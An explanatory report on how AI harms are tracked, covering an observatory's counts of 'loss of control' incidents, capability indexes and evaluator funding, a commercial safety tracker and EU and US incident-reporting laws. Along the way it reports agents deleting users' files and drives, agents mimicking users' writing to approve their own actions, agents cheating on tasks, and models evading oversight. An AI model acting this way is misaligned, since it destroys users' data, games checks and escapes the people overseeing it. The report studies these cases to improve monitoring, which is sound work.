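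The Centre compared July's increase to the one in February, five months before the disclosures. That earlier surge is further evidence that counts can jump without news of this kind. Publicity probably added to the July count but is unlikely to account for most of the increase.

The fall between March and June attracted much less comment but is at least as interesting, because the daily rate roughly halved while the use of agents was presumably still growing. Developers may have fixed some of the most common faults. Users may also have stopped posting about faults, such as agents deleting files, once they became familiar. If so, the Observatory's counts depend on public attention, much as newspaper coverage does, and a quiet month is little evidence of how agents are behaving.

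### What the incidents contain

Most of the cases are less serious than the phrase "loss of control" suggests. In the best-known example from the summer, described in Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class and could not restore that person's place. In other cases, agents have copied their users' writing style to approve their own actions.

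Some cases from the first five months caused serious data loss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted a system that held two and a half years of student work, and a Google coding tool wiped a user's entire drive when told to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence may explain the most harmful cases better than scheming. A screenshot may not show whether a tool misread an instruction or defied it.

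The Observatory stresses that most of its incidents caused no significant harm. The OECD would therefore class many of them as hazards, and some would not qualify for the AI Incident Database because they were ordinary inconveniences. This partly explains why Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the database, though they attribute the gap mainly to how news is selected. The two counts measure different things, so neither can be used to work out how much the other misses.

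Eastern Eye reported that a growing proportion of incidents were of higher severity because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved. This claim should be interpreted cautiously if it rests on the score out of nine. Shaffer Shane and colleagues designed that score to rank posts for further investigation, and it depends heavily on the strength of the evidence. Better screenshots would raise it even if the behaviour stayed the same. The scoring model also rates each post separately for harm, and monthly totals by harm rating would be more informative.

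### Start date and later counts

The Observatory's earliest data are from 12 October 2025, which is the relevant start date for following the trend, but news reports give later dates. Eastern Eye and The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) both say that monitoring began in November, probably because that is the first full calendar month of data. Daily News says that the Observatory was established in February 2026, probably because the Centre introduced the project publicly around then.

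Shaffer Shane and colleagues must have produced the final scores for the autumn posts months after users wrote them, because Opus 4.6 did not exist until February 2026 and the model comparison that led to its selection included GPT-5.4, released in March. Scoring the posts late had the advantage that one model judged the whole period by the same standard. The published results show that the posts exist and that software can sort them, but they do not demonstrate the rapid warning that was the main reason for building the Observatory.

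The running total is uncertain too. Daily News reports 1,664 incidents by August 2026, apparently since tracking began, whereas Eastern Eye and Banyan Hill report more than 1,600 in 2026 alone. The choice of start date probably changes the total by several hundred incidents, because the first figure would include those from late 2025.

The latest published rate covers the 30 days to 7 August. On 8 September InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reported the Centre's assessment that the previous two months had been the highest on record, but gave no new number. Hindustan Times was still using the August rate in late November. Three months without a new public figure is a long time for a monitor meant to provide warning within hours, even if the software kept running.

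### One platform, one funder

The Observatory's costs are probably modest, since models do most of the reading. In the first five months, the cheap model screened an average of about 22,000 posts a day, and Opus 4.6 scored about 1,200. The Observatory's weak points are the few organisations it depends on.

Every incident comes from X, whose users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts. Developers using AI at work posted most of this year's cases. A nurse or a benefits officer whose AI system misbehaves is less likely to have an account there, and their employer's confidentiality rules may forbid posting a screenshot. X could also restrict access to its posts or charge more for it. X belongs to the same corporate group as Grok, a chatbot that appears several times in the data, so the Observatory depends on data from a company whose product it monitors.

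AISI's Challenge Fund paid for developing the prototype and drafting the paper. This is project funding, and the paper gives neither the amount nor an end date. Government backing lends the counts some credibility, but AISI has many other uses for its budget, and a prototype is easy to drop once it has shown that the approach works. AISI also runs tests, and its own agents misbehaved in July. The rule against counting tests excludes that case from the totals without anyone having to favour the funder.

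Shaffer Shane and colleagues want AI safety institutes, AI developers and researchers to invest in expanding this kind of monitoring and making it a lasting institution, though they do not say how much to invest or who should run it. They also propose searching Reddit and GitHub, prioritizing shared chat links because users cannot doctor them, and checking the findings against companies' internal data. The Observatory's staff have since called for a legal duty on AI companies to monitor and report serious cases.

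Adding platforms would improve coverage but make new counts hard to compare with earlier ones. If adding Reddit in January doubled the number of posts collected, that month's incident count would jump even if incidents had not become more common. The Observatory could keep publishing the figure for X alone beside the combined one. Whenever it replaces its scoring model, it should also publish the old model's figure beside the new one for at least a few months, because so many incidents score right at the threshold that a different model could change the count.

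Outsiders have published little criticism. Banyan Hill made the most important objection, that more people using agents would raise the count even if the failure rate stayed the same, and cautioned that AI had not become twice as likely to escape control between June and July. The Centre accepts much of this. According to InternetUA, it warned that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public. No outside group appears to have rescored a sample of the posts, which would take little work and would help show how many of the 5s are justified.

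Comparison with other records is also difficult. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article from October 2026, noted that there is no common international record of such failures and near misses. That month, three US agencies published voluntary practices that define "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach their limits without anyone directing them to. The practices are aimed mainly at training and testing, which the Observatory excludes. A US register built on that definition would have few cases in common with the Observatory's 1,600.

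## Tracking what AI models can do: Epoch AI, METR and government institutes

The Loss of Control Observatory can only record past events. Capability trackers give each new AI model the same tests they gave earlier models. The scores form a capability series, which shows roughly when a harm became possible.

In December 2025 AISI reported that AI systems were "helping non-experts succeed at lab work" they previously could not do, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. Incident databases record events, so they could not have recorded this ability, but their editors could use the finding to decide what to search for.

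Knowing when AI gained an ability can help explain a rise in misuse. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents, used to list finding new security flaws in software among the things AI would probably do one day. It dropped the item because AI can already do it, according to a footnote on its website, but the footnote is undated. Hacking scores recorded over time would show whether the ability came before a rise in computer break-ins.

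Harm requires more than a capable model, since the model may refuse a request and criminals may not think to make it. A rising score on a capability test is a reason to look for the related kind of harm, but only incident records can show whether it has occurred.

### When a test fills up

Epoch AI, a research non-profit that collects and compares test results, runs a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points on it, and a couple of badly worded problems could hide that gain.

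*A benchmark is a sensor*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that every test measures precisely only around its own level of difficulty. Very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%.

METR's best-known series measures models by task length instead of a percentage score. It estimates how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete half the time. This length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR also publishes the much shorter length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A business deciding which tasks to leave unsupervised needs the 80% figure, but the 50% figure may matter more for misuse, because a hacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

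METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, so its longest tasks limit what it can measure. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even 31 such tasks cannot distinguish between two models that complete nearly all of them. Longer tasks are slow to write and check, and METR warns in the title of an article linked from its home page that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

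### How an index joins old tests to new ones

Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index compares the difficulty of two tests wherever the same models have taken both. The method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test from all the results together. A simplified version of the formula is:

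expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 3^(difficulty − capability))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. It scores 75% if its capability is one step above the difficulty and 90% if two steps above, or 25% if one step below and 10% if two steps below. The ratio of right to wrong answers triples with each step up, a factor chosen here to give round percentages. The real index also has a separate slope for each test, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability.

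Suppose five models come out one after another. Testers begin with an old test, add a new one when scores on the old one get close to the maximum, and then drop the old one. The scores are invented.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not run | 0 |
| B | 75% | 10% | 1 |
| C | 90% | 25% | 2 |
| D | not run | 75% | 4 |
| E | not run | 90% | 5 |

The old test's difficulty is set at 0, so the old scores put A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. B scored 10% on the new test, which puts B two steps below its difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 3. C is one step below, which also gives 3. D's 75% puts it one step above the new test's difficulty, at 4, and E's 90% puts it two steps above, at 5. On the old test, D and E would have scored about 98.8% and 99.6%, and progress would seem to have stopped.

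The calculation relies heavily on B and C. Suppose only C had taken both tests, and some of the new questions had leaked into its training data, so that it scored 50% instead of 25%. The new test would appear to have a difficulty of 2, and D and E would be rated 3 and 4. Every later model would be rated a step too low, and the series would show a false slowdown when the testers changed tests. With many shared models and tests, a single bad score distorts the results much less, which is the main advantage of using 41.

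Linking also assumes that all the tests measure the same ability. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent extension of Epoch's method, challenges this assumption. Some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and a single scale of difficulty cannot represent that, so the extension fits four separate skills. Epoch's own analysis, which it summarised as "General Capability + Claudiness", also found that Anthropic's models have a distinct profile. This matters for harm monitoring because a criminal needs one particular skill, and a model could improve a good deal in chemistry and little elsewhere while the index barely moved.

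Epoch AI's index covers weaker models less thoroughly. In a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch said that it tends to test the most advanced models first. Offenders who want to avoid a company's safeguards may use smaller models on their own computers, so coverage is thinnest for some of the models most likely to interest them. The index also needs new, harder tests, because if models reached top scores on all 41, it would stop measuring progress, just as a single test does.

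*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, argues that the index can also detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's shorter account for general readers, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledges that the paper tested only a simple case, in which progress speeds up at a single moment. A real acceleration might be gradual.

### What the companies let outsiders see

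Public indexes mostly cover models that companies have already released. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

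METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), the blogger thezvi points out that if you look only at public models, you could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. That argument no longer holds once unreleased models are included.

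The main remaining figure is a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version uses hundreds of mostly internal tests and has too few links to public tests for its scores to be comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the 1.9 from public data.

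Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but a weaker one for withholding a single growth figure that could be published without explaining how Anthropic achieved it.

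A series can continue despite redaction. METR saw the evidence, so if it gets the same access next autumn, it can compare the two years in private and publish the difference. But the series then depends on Anthropic's willingness to repeat the exercise, and on METR keeping people who know what the first dataset contained.

How much a company hides probably depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misbehaving agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is much more valuable to a competitor than evidence about misbehaving agents.

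Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms. Six METR researchers will have company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company gave up its right to block their publications and may ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may describe what it removed and say whether it agreed with the removal. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this arrangement, so the next assessment should reveal more, unless Anthropic counts the causes of its faster progress as details of model architecture.

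OpenAI also announced outside assessors in November, but on four different sets of terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, with staff OpenAI selects, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers OpenAI approved. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the announcements. If Apollo found fewer problems at OpenAI than METR found at Anthropic, readers could not tell whether OpenAI was safer or had shown its assessor less.

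Coverage already depends on which companies give evaluators access. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR's *Updates* page lists seven reviews or tests that cover only Anthropic, three that cover only OpenAI and none that cover only Google, Meta or xAI. Some of this work is also brief. METR staff had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, starting with two, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than their own.

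### Epoch AI's grants and its largest donor

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and, for earmarked donations, their purpose. Few monitors publish this much about their income. The table totals, in thousands of dollars, the entries from June 2022 to October 2026 that have an amount.

| Donor | General support | Tied to a purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
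| Coefficient Giving | 44,436 | 3,410 | 47,846 |
| All others | 1,746 | 465 | 2,211 |
| Total | 46,182 | 3,875 | 50,057 |

General support makes up 92% of the money, and Epoch can spend it on salaries or on keeping an old series going. The largest tied grant is $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. When it runs out, Epoch must find a new grant for the tracker or pay for it from general funds. No grant on the list is tied to the Capabilities Index, so the index depends entirely on general support and whatever Epoch earns.

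Coefficient Giving supplied 96% of the listed donations. Its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million is slightly larger than all its earlier general grants to Epoch combined. Since 2023, these grants have come 12 to 18 months apart. If the April 2025 grant of $8.5 million was meant to last until October 2026, Epoch was spending at least $5.7 million of Coefficient's money a year. At that rate, all the general support from other donors since 2023 would cover less than four months.

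The list leaves out income from contracts, which would lower the 96% by an unknown amount if it were included. Epoch has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, among others, and it developed FrontierMath with OpenAI. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable from this work. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as a hedge that would give it more money if AI advanced quickly. More contracts with AI companies would make Epoch less dependent on one donor but more dependent on the companies whose models it compares.

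### METR's donors and the UK's public budget

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Most of that period came before the July disclosures, so the surge of public attention can explain only part of the sum. METR's donors include several foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and AISI. AI companies do give it significant free use of their models. If a company withdrew that, METR would have to pay for tests that become more expensive as the tasks get longer. In July, by contrast, Epoch received $600,000 from Coefficient for computing.

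Other evaluators set different limits on funding. Transluce accepts donations from AI developers' employees and discloses how much they give. In 2025, OpenAI employees supplied 6% of its revenue and Anthropic employees 32%, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Disclosure lets readers judge the conflict of interest, but it does not protect Transluce's income if a fall in Anthropic's value or an unwelcome report deters that company's employees from giving.

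Some critics find even METR's rule too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind many evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel about evaluators of oil companies with similar ties. The essay does not identify a finding that a donor changed, and mainly concerns whether the public can trust these groups. Shared donors are a problem for continuity even if they never interfere. Coefficient has also paid for incident monitoring, so a change in its strategy could weaken records of both harms and capabilities in the same year.

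Hiring is a more pressing problem for METR than money. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, said it had struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. Many people with the right skills work at AI companies, as Barnes once did, so hiring quickly would probably add to the ties that Bak-Coleman objects to.

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading models before their release. Because it has a public budget, it does not have to seek foundation funding every 18 months, but ministers can change its priorities or cut its funds. Some of its money also goes to other monitors, including METR in California and the Loss of Control Observatory, so a cut could affect them too.

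AISI is publicly funded, but its Alignment Project also takes company money. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the project, which supports research on making AI act as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the project's fund of just over £27 million. The money is for research grants, not for testing OpenAI's models, but METR's policy would still rule out accepting it.

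Governments can also pay for tracking as customers. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, has a contract with METR for technical help in assessing loss of control, and Epoch lists consultations for the office. The contract is a small part of METR's income, but a regulator that needs the same measurement every year has a practical reason to keep buying it, even when newspapers have moved on.

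### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that measures how easily people can misuse models and how agents behave while working. It covers 17 tests and 78 model releases. One test counts how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which a general capability score would not show. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days before Neon, in 18.6%.

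The cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain small differences near the top of the ranking, but not the gap between 0.8% and the 62.8% that iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In July 2026, AISI also measured cheating, which it defined as going outside the scope of a test or doing something the rules prohibited. It used another AI model to read the records, and it treats its results as minimum estimates because that model may have missed cases. AISI's rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's, which come from different tasks.

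Gray Swan says that it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its most plausible reason to keep paying is that the tracker advertises its services, since a company that reads about a badly behaved model may hire Gray Swan to protect its own agents. Gray Swan therefore has a reason to publish promptly when a prominent model comes out, but little reason to retest old models or keep a test that no longer attracts readers. It also has an interest in the results looking alarming.

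Gray Swan has other conflicts of interest to watch. It is releasing 12 new safety tests that it developed with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. But Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which suggests no favouritism so far. On 2 December the tracker added results for a version of the same model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of Gray Swan's own line of protected models, so the company now scores its own product with a test it wrote.

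Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which should make its tests last longer. But if the company stopped running the tests, outsiders would have the old charts and could not add to them. Gray Swan could lower this risk by giving a copy of the questions to AISI or a university, which would agree to keep them secret and be allowed to run the tests if Gray Swan stops. Version changes can also break the series. The hidden-instructions test is already on version 2.0, and its scores can be compared with earlier ones only if some models were tested on both versions.

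## Legal duties to report AI incidents in Europe and the United States

Every monitor described so far depends on someone choosing to continue it, whether a donor, an editor or a company that wants publicity. A legal duty to report removes much of that choice. If a developer must notify an office within 15 days of discovering an incident, the deadline is the same whether or not reporters are covering rogue agents that week. The office also learns of events that no journalist has heard about.

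A duty to report incidents achieves little unless an office receives the reports and has people to read them. Assessing 500 reports a year, at two working days each, would take four or five full-time officials. The law also needs a threshold for reporting, which determines whether the office hears about a wrongful arrest or only about a catastrophe. Researchers and the people who maintain incident databases learn nothing from the reports unless the office publishes them, or at least totals.

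Reporting deadlines usually start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic did not discover its model's April 2026 intrusion until July, so a 15-day limit would have started only then. A duty to report therefore does little about harms that a company has not looked for, unless the law also requires the company to look for them.

### One European duty in force, another without systems to cover

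The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The one already in force applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces parts of the Act. Under Article 113, this duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The power to fine these developers took effect a year later.

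More precise deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists them:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

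The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It may group several similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports could be lower than the number of incidents.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets welfare benefits. The provider must report a serious incident to the national regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or infringes people's rights on a wide scale. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission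 immediately.

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it does not yet cover any systems. The EU's amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed obligations.

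The amendment's preamble blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to run the system. The EU had written the reporting duty years in advance, but the Commission was also late with its guidance on it. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced only a draft on 26 September.

Coverage will be partial even after December 2027. The European Union exempted high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the duty as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Reports will increase as the duty covers more systems, which will distort the early figures. If it covers a tenth of the systems in use in 2028 and half in 2031, reports will rise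 fivefold with no change in the number of systems or their failure rate.

The amendment did strengthen the arrangements for receiving reports. When the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, reports will normally go to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national regulator. The same applies to systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU has promised the AI Office adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money depends on the EU's budget negotiations. The office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, but fines go into the general budget.

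The Act also comes closest to requiring companies to search for incidents, because providers of high-risk systems must monitor those systems after sale. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the providers' monitoring plans.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

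The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model, unauthorised access to it or loss of control over it, if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

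Based on the published facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion in California. Nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models were hacking as part of a test of their hacking ability. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because reports are confidential. California's law would not require a report on the Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims either. CalMatters (2025) noted that the law also leaves out systems that governments use to score people for benefits or fraud, so a Californian version of the Dutch childcare scandal would not have to be reported.

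SB 53 has one regular reporting requirement that applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries could provide a steady record between incidents, but only officials who need the information may read them. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, which the state's cybersecurity centre runs. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

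New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares California's definition of an incident, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when developers determine that an incident has happened or have reasonable grounds to believe one has, which makes it harder to delay a report with a long internal investigation. Developers need the state's agreement to submit their quarterly summaries on a different schedule.

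Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers will share the cost of running it. The office therefore won't have to seek donations or compete with schools and hospitals for its running costs. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

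| Law | Who reports | Limit | Receiving office | First public summary | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2–15 days, under the code | AI Office | none required | in force |
| EU, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | 2–15 days | national regulators, sometimes AI Office | none required | no systems covered until December 2027 |
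| California, SB 53 | frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2027 | in force |
| New York, RAISE Act | frontier developers | 72 hours | office in Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2028 | starts 1 January 2027 |

### What the public will see

No authority appears to have published any reports or totals under these laws. Article 73 requires national regulators to inform the Commission but not the public. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies that break the rules, but these are not incident reports.

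California is due to produce the first aggregate figures on reported incidents. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public records requests but requires a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. The State of California's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date, with further dates every January until 2038. New York's first summary is due a year after California's.

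The law therefore shortens the reporting lag much more for officials than for the public. If a New York developer discovers an incident on 4 January 2027, it must tell the state by 7 January, but the public may not learn of the incident until January 2028. That wait would be longer than the 283 days that readers of Anthropic's September report waited to learn of its oldest possible case.

The totals will probably be too small to show a trend. If two reportable incidents happened in an average year, chance alone would produce none in about one year in seven and four or more in about as many, so a real doubling would take several years to detect. Cases are also hard to anonymize when only a handful of companies train models this large, so officials may leave out the details that would make a single case useful. California's office could make a low number more informative by also publishing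 how many reports it received from the public and how many of those it reviewed.

### Federal bills and the White House Accord

Two House bills introduced a week apart in June 2026 take opposite approaches. Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, with a Republican and another Democrat as co-sponsors. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477. Neither appears to have become law, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

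Reporting under H.R. 9333 would be voluntary. The version that Ross offered on 20 June, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm follows. NIST could pass the database to a university or research institution.

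The bill's provisions on actual incidents are more cautious. NIST would bring people together to agree on definitions, consider a voluntary reporting process and assess whether tracking would be worth the cost. It would report to Congress within three years. The bill provides no funding for this work, so NIST would have to pay for it from its existing budget or win new funds each year.

Moran's bill would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious, according to PYMNTS. Reportable events include models trying to evade human oversight, so the bill could cover some cases that SB 53 leaves out because nobody was injured. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day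 counted separately. The bill would keep the reports from the public.

The White House Accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. These self-supervision measures could improve detection, because an internal team might find what Anthropic missed in April, but they do not give the government or the public a continuing record of incidents.

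### What would outlast a change of government

The Accord is the most fragile of these arrangements. It depends on the president's interest and the companies' consent, and a new administration could abandon it without asking Congress. Auditors with long contracts might continue for a while, but the companies would not have to renew those contracts.

A new governor alone cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In California, Gavin Newsom's successor takes office on 4 January 2027, three days after the first summary is due. The successor will have to continue the reporting system but can influence its staffing. New York's office is less vulnerable to staffing cuts because developers pay for it.

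The larger threat to both state laws comes from the federal government. National Law Review noted that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them.

California and New York also let developers meet their reporting duties by following a federal rule, or even a guidance document, if the state designates the federal reporting standards as equivalent or stricter. New York still requires these developers to send it copies of their reports, but California does not. If California designated a federal system, its own office could stop receiving reports, and its yearly total could fall to zero while incidents continued. If a later administration then withdrew the federal system, California would have to restart its own after a gap.

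The EU's duties are the hardest to repeal, because changing them requires the approval of the European Parliament and a majority of national governments, but they are evidently easier to postpone. If Congress passed H.R. 9333, the programme would remain in law under a new president, but without its own funding it might be reduced to a web page.

### Does liability explain the missing records?

When Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, the plan was for companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. After eight years, that has not happened on the scale he hoped for. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that liability is the main obstacle. An incident record describes harm that could be the basis of a lawsuit, and courts can order companies to hand over their documents. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about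 social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending. Companies facing such lawsuits have reason not to record exactly how their products hurt people.

The incentive is real, but McGregor does not name a company that stopped keeping records because of it. Companies also keep bug reports, user complaints and logs, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". Courts can obtain those too, so avoiding the word "incident" gives little protection. Fear of lawsuits is more likely to discourage companies from writing an analysis of the cause or sharing it with outsiders. OpenAI's July disclosure is evidence for both sides. The company published an account of its own failure, as others do in voluntary misuse reports, but by the end of September state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records and an advocacy group had sued it.

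Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported opposing views of the legal risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, replied that a company could show a court it had acted reasonably if it took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements. Her argument works for a company that fixed the fault, but a company that recorded the fault and kept selling the product would be worse off, and those are the most important cases for a register to include.

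McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good public statistics, people will blame every company for the harm done by the least responsible one. The whole industry would therefore benefit from a shared record, but voluntary sharing fails because the legal risk falls only on the companies that contribute. A legal duty to report changes these incentives because competitors have to file too.

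Confidentiality under the state laws stops a journalist from obtaining a report from the state, but it does not clearly stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy. Moran's bill would go further by letting a company keep its legal protections when it files. Aviation rules go further still and protect the people who report.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This would probably make products safer, but it would not add to the sparse public record of incidents.

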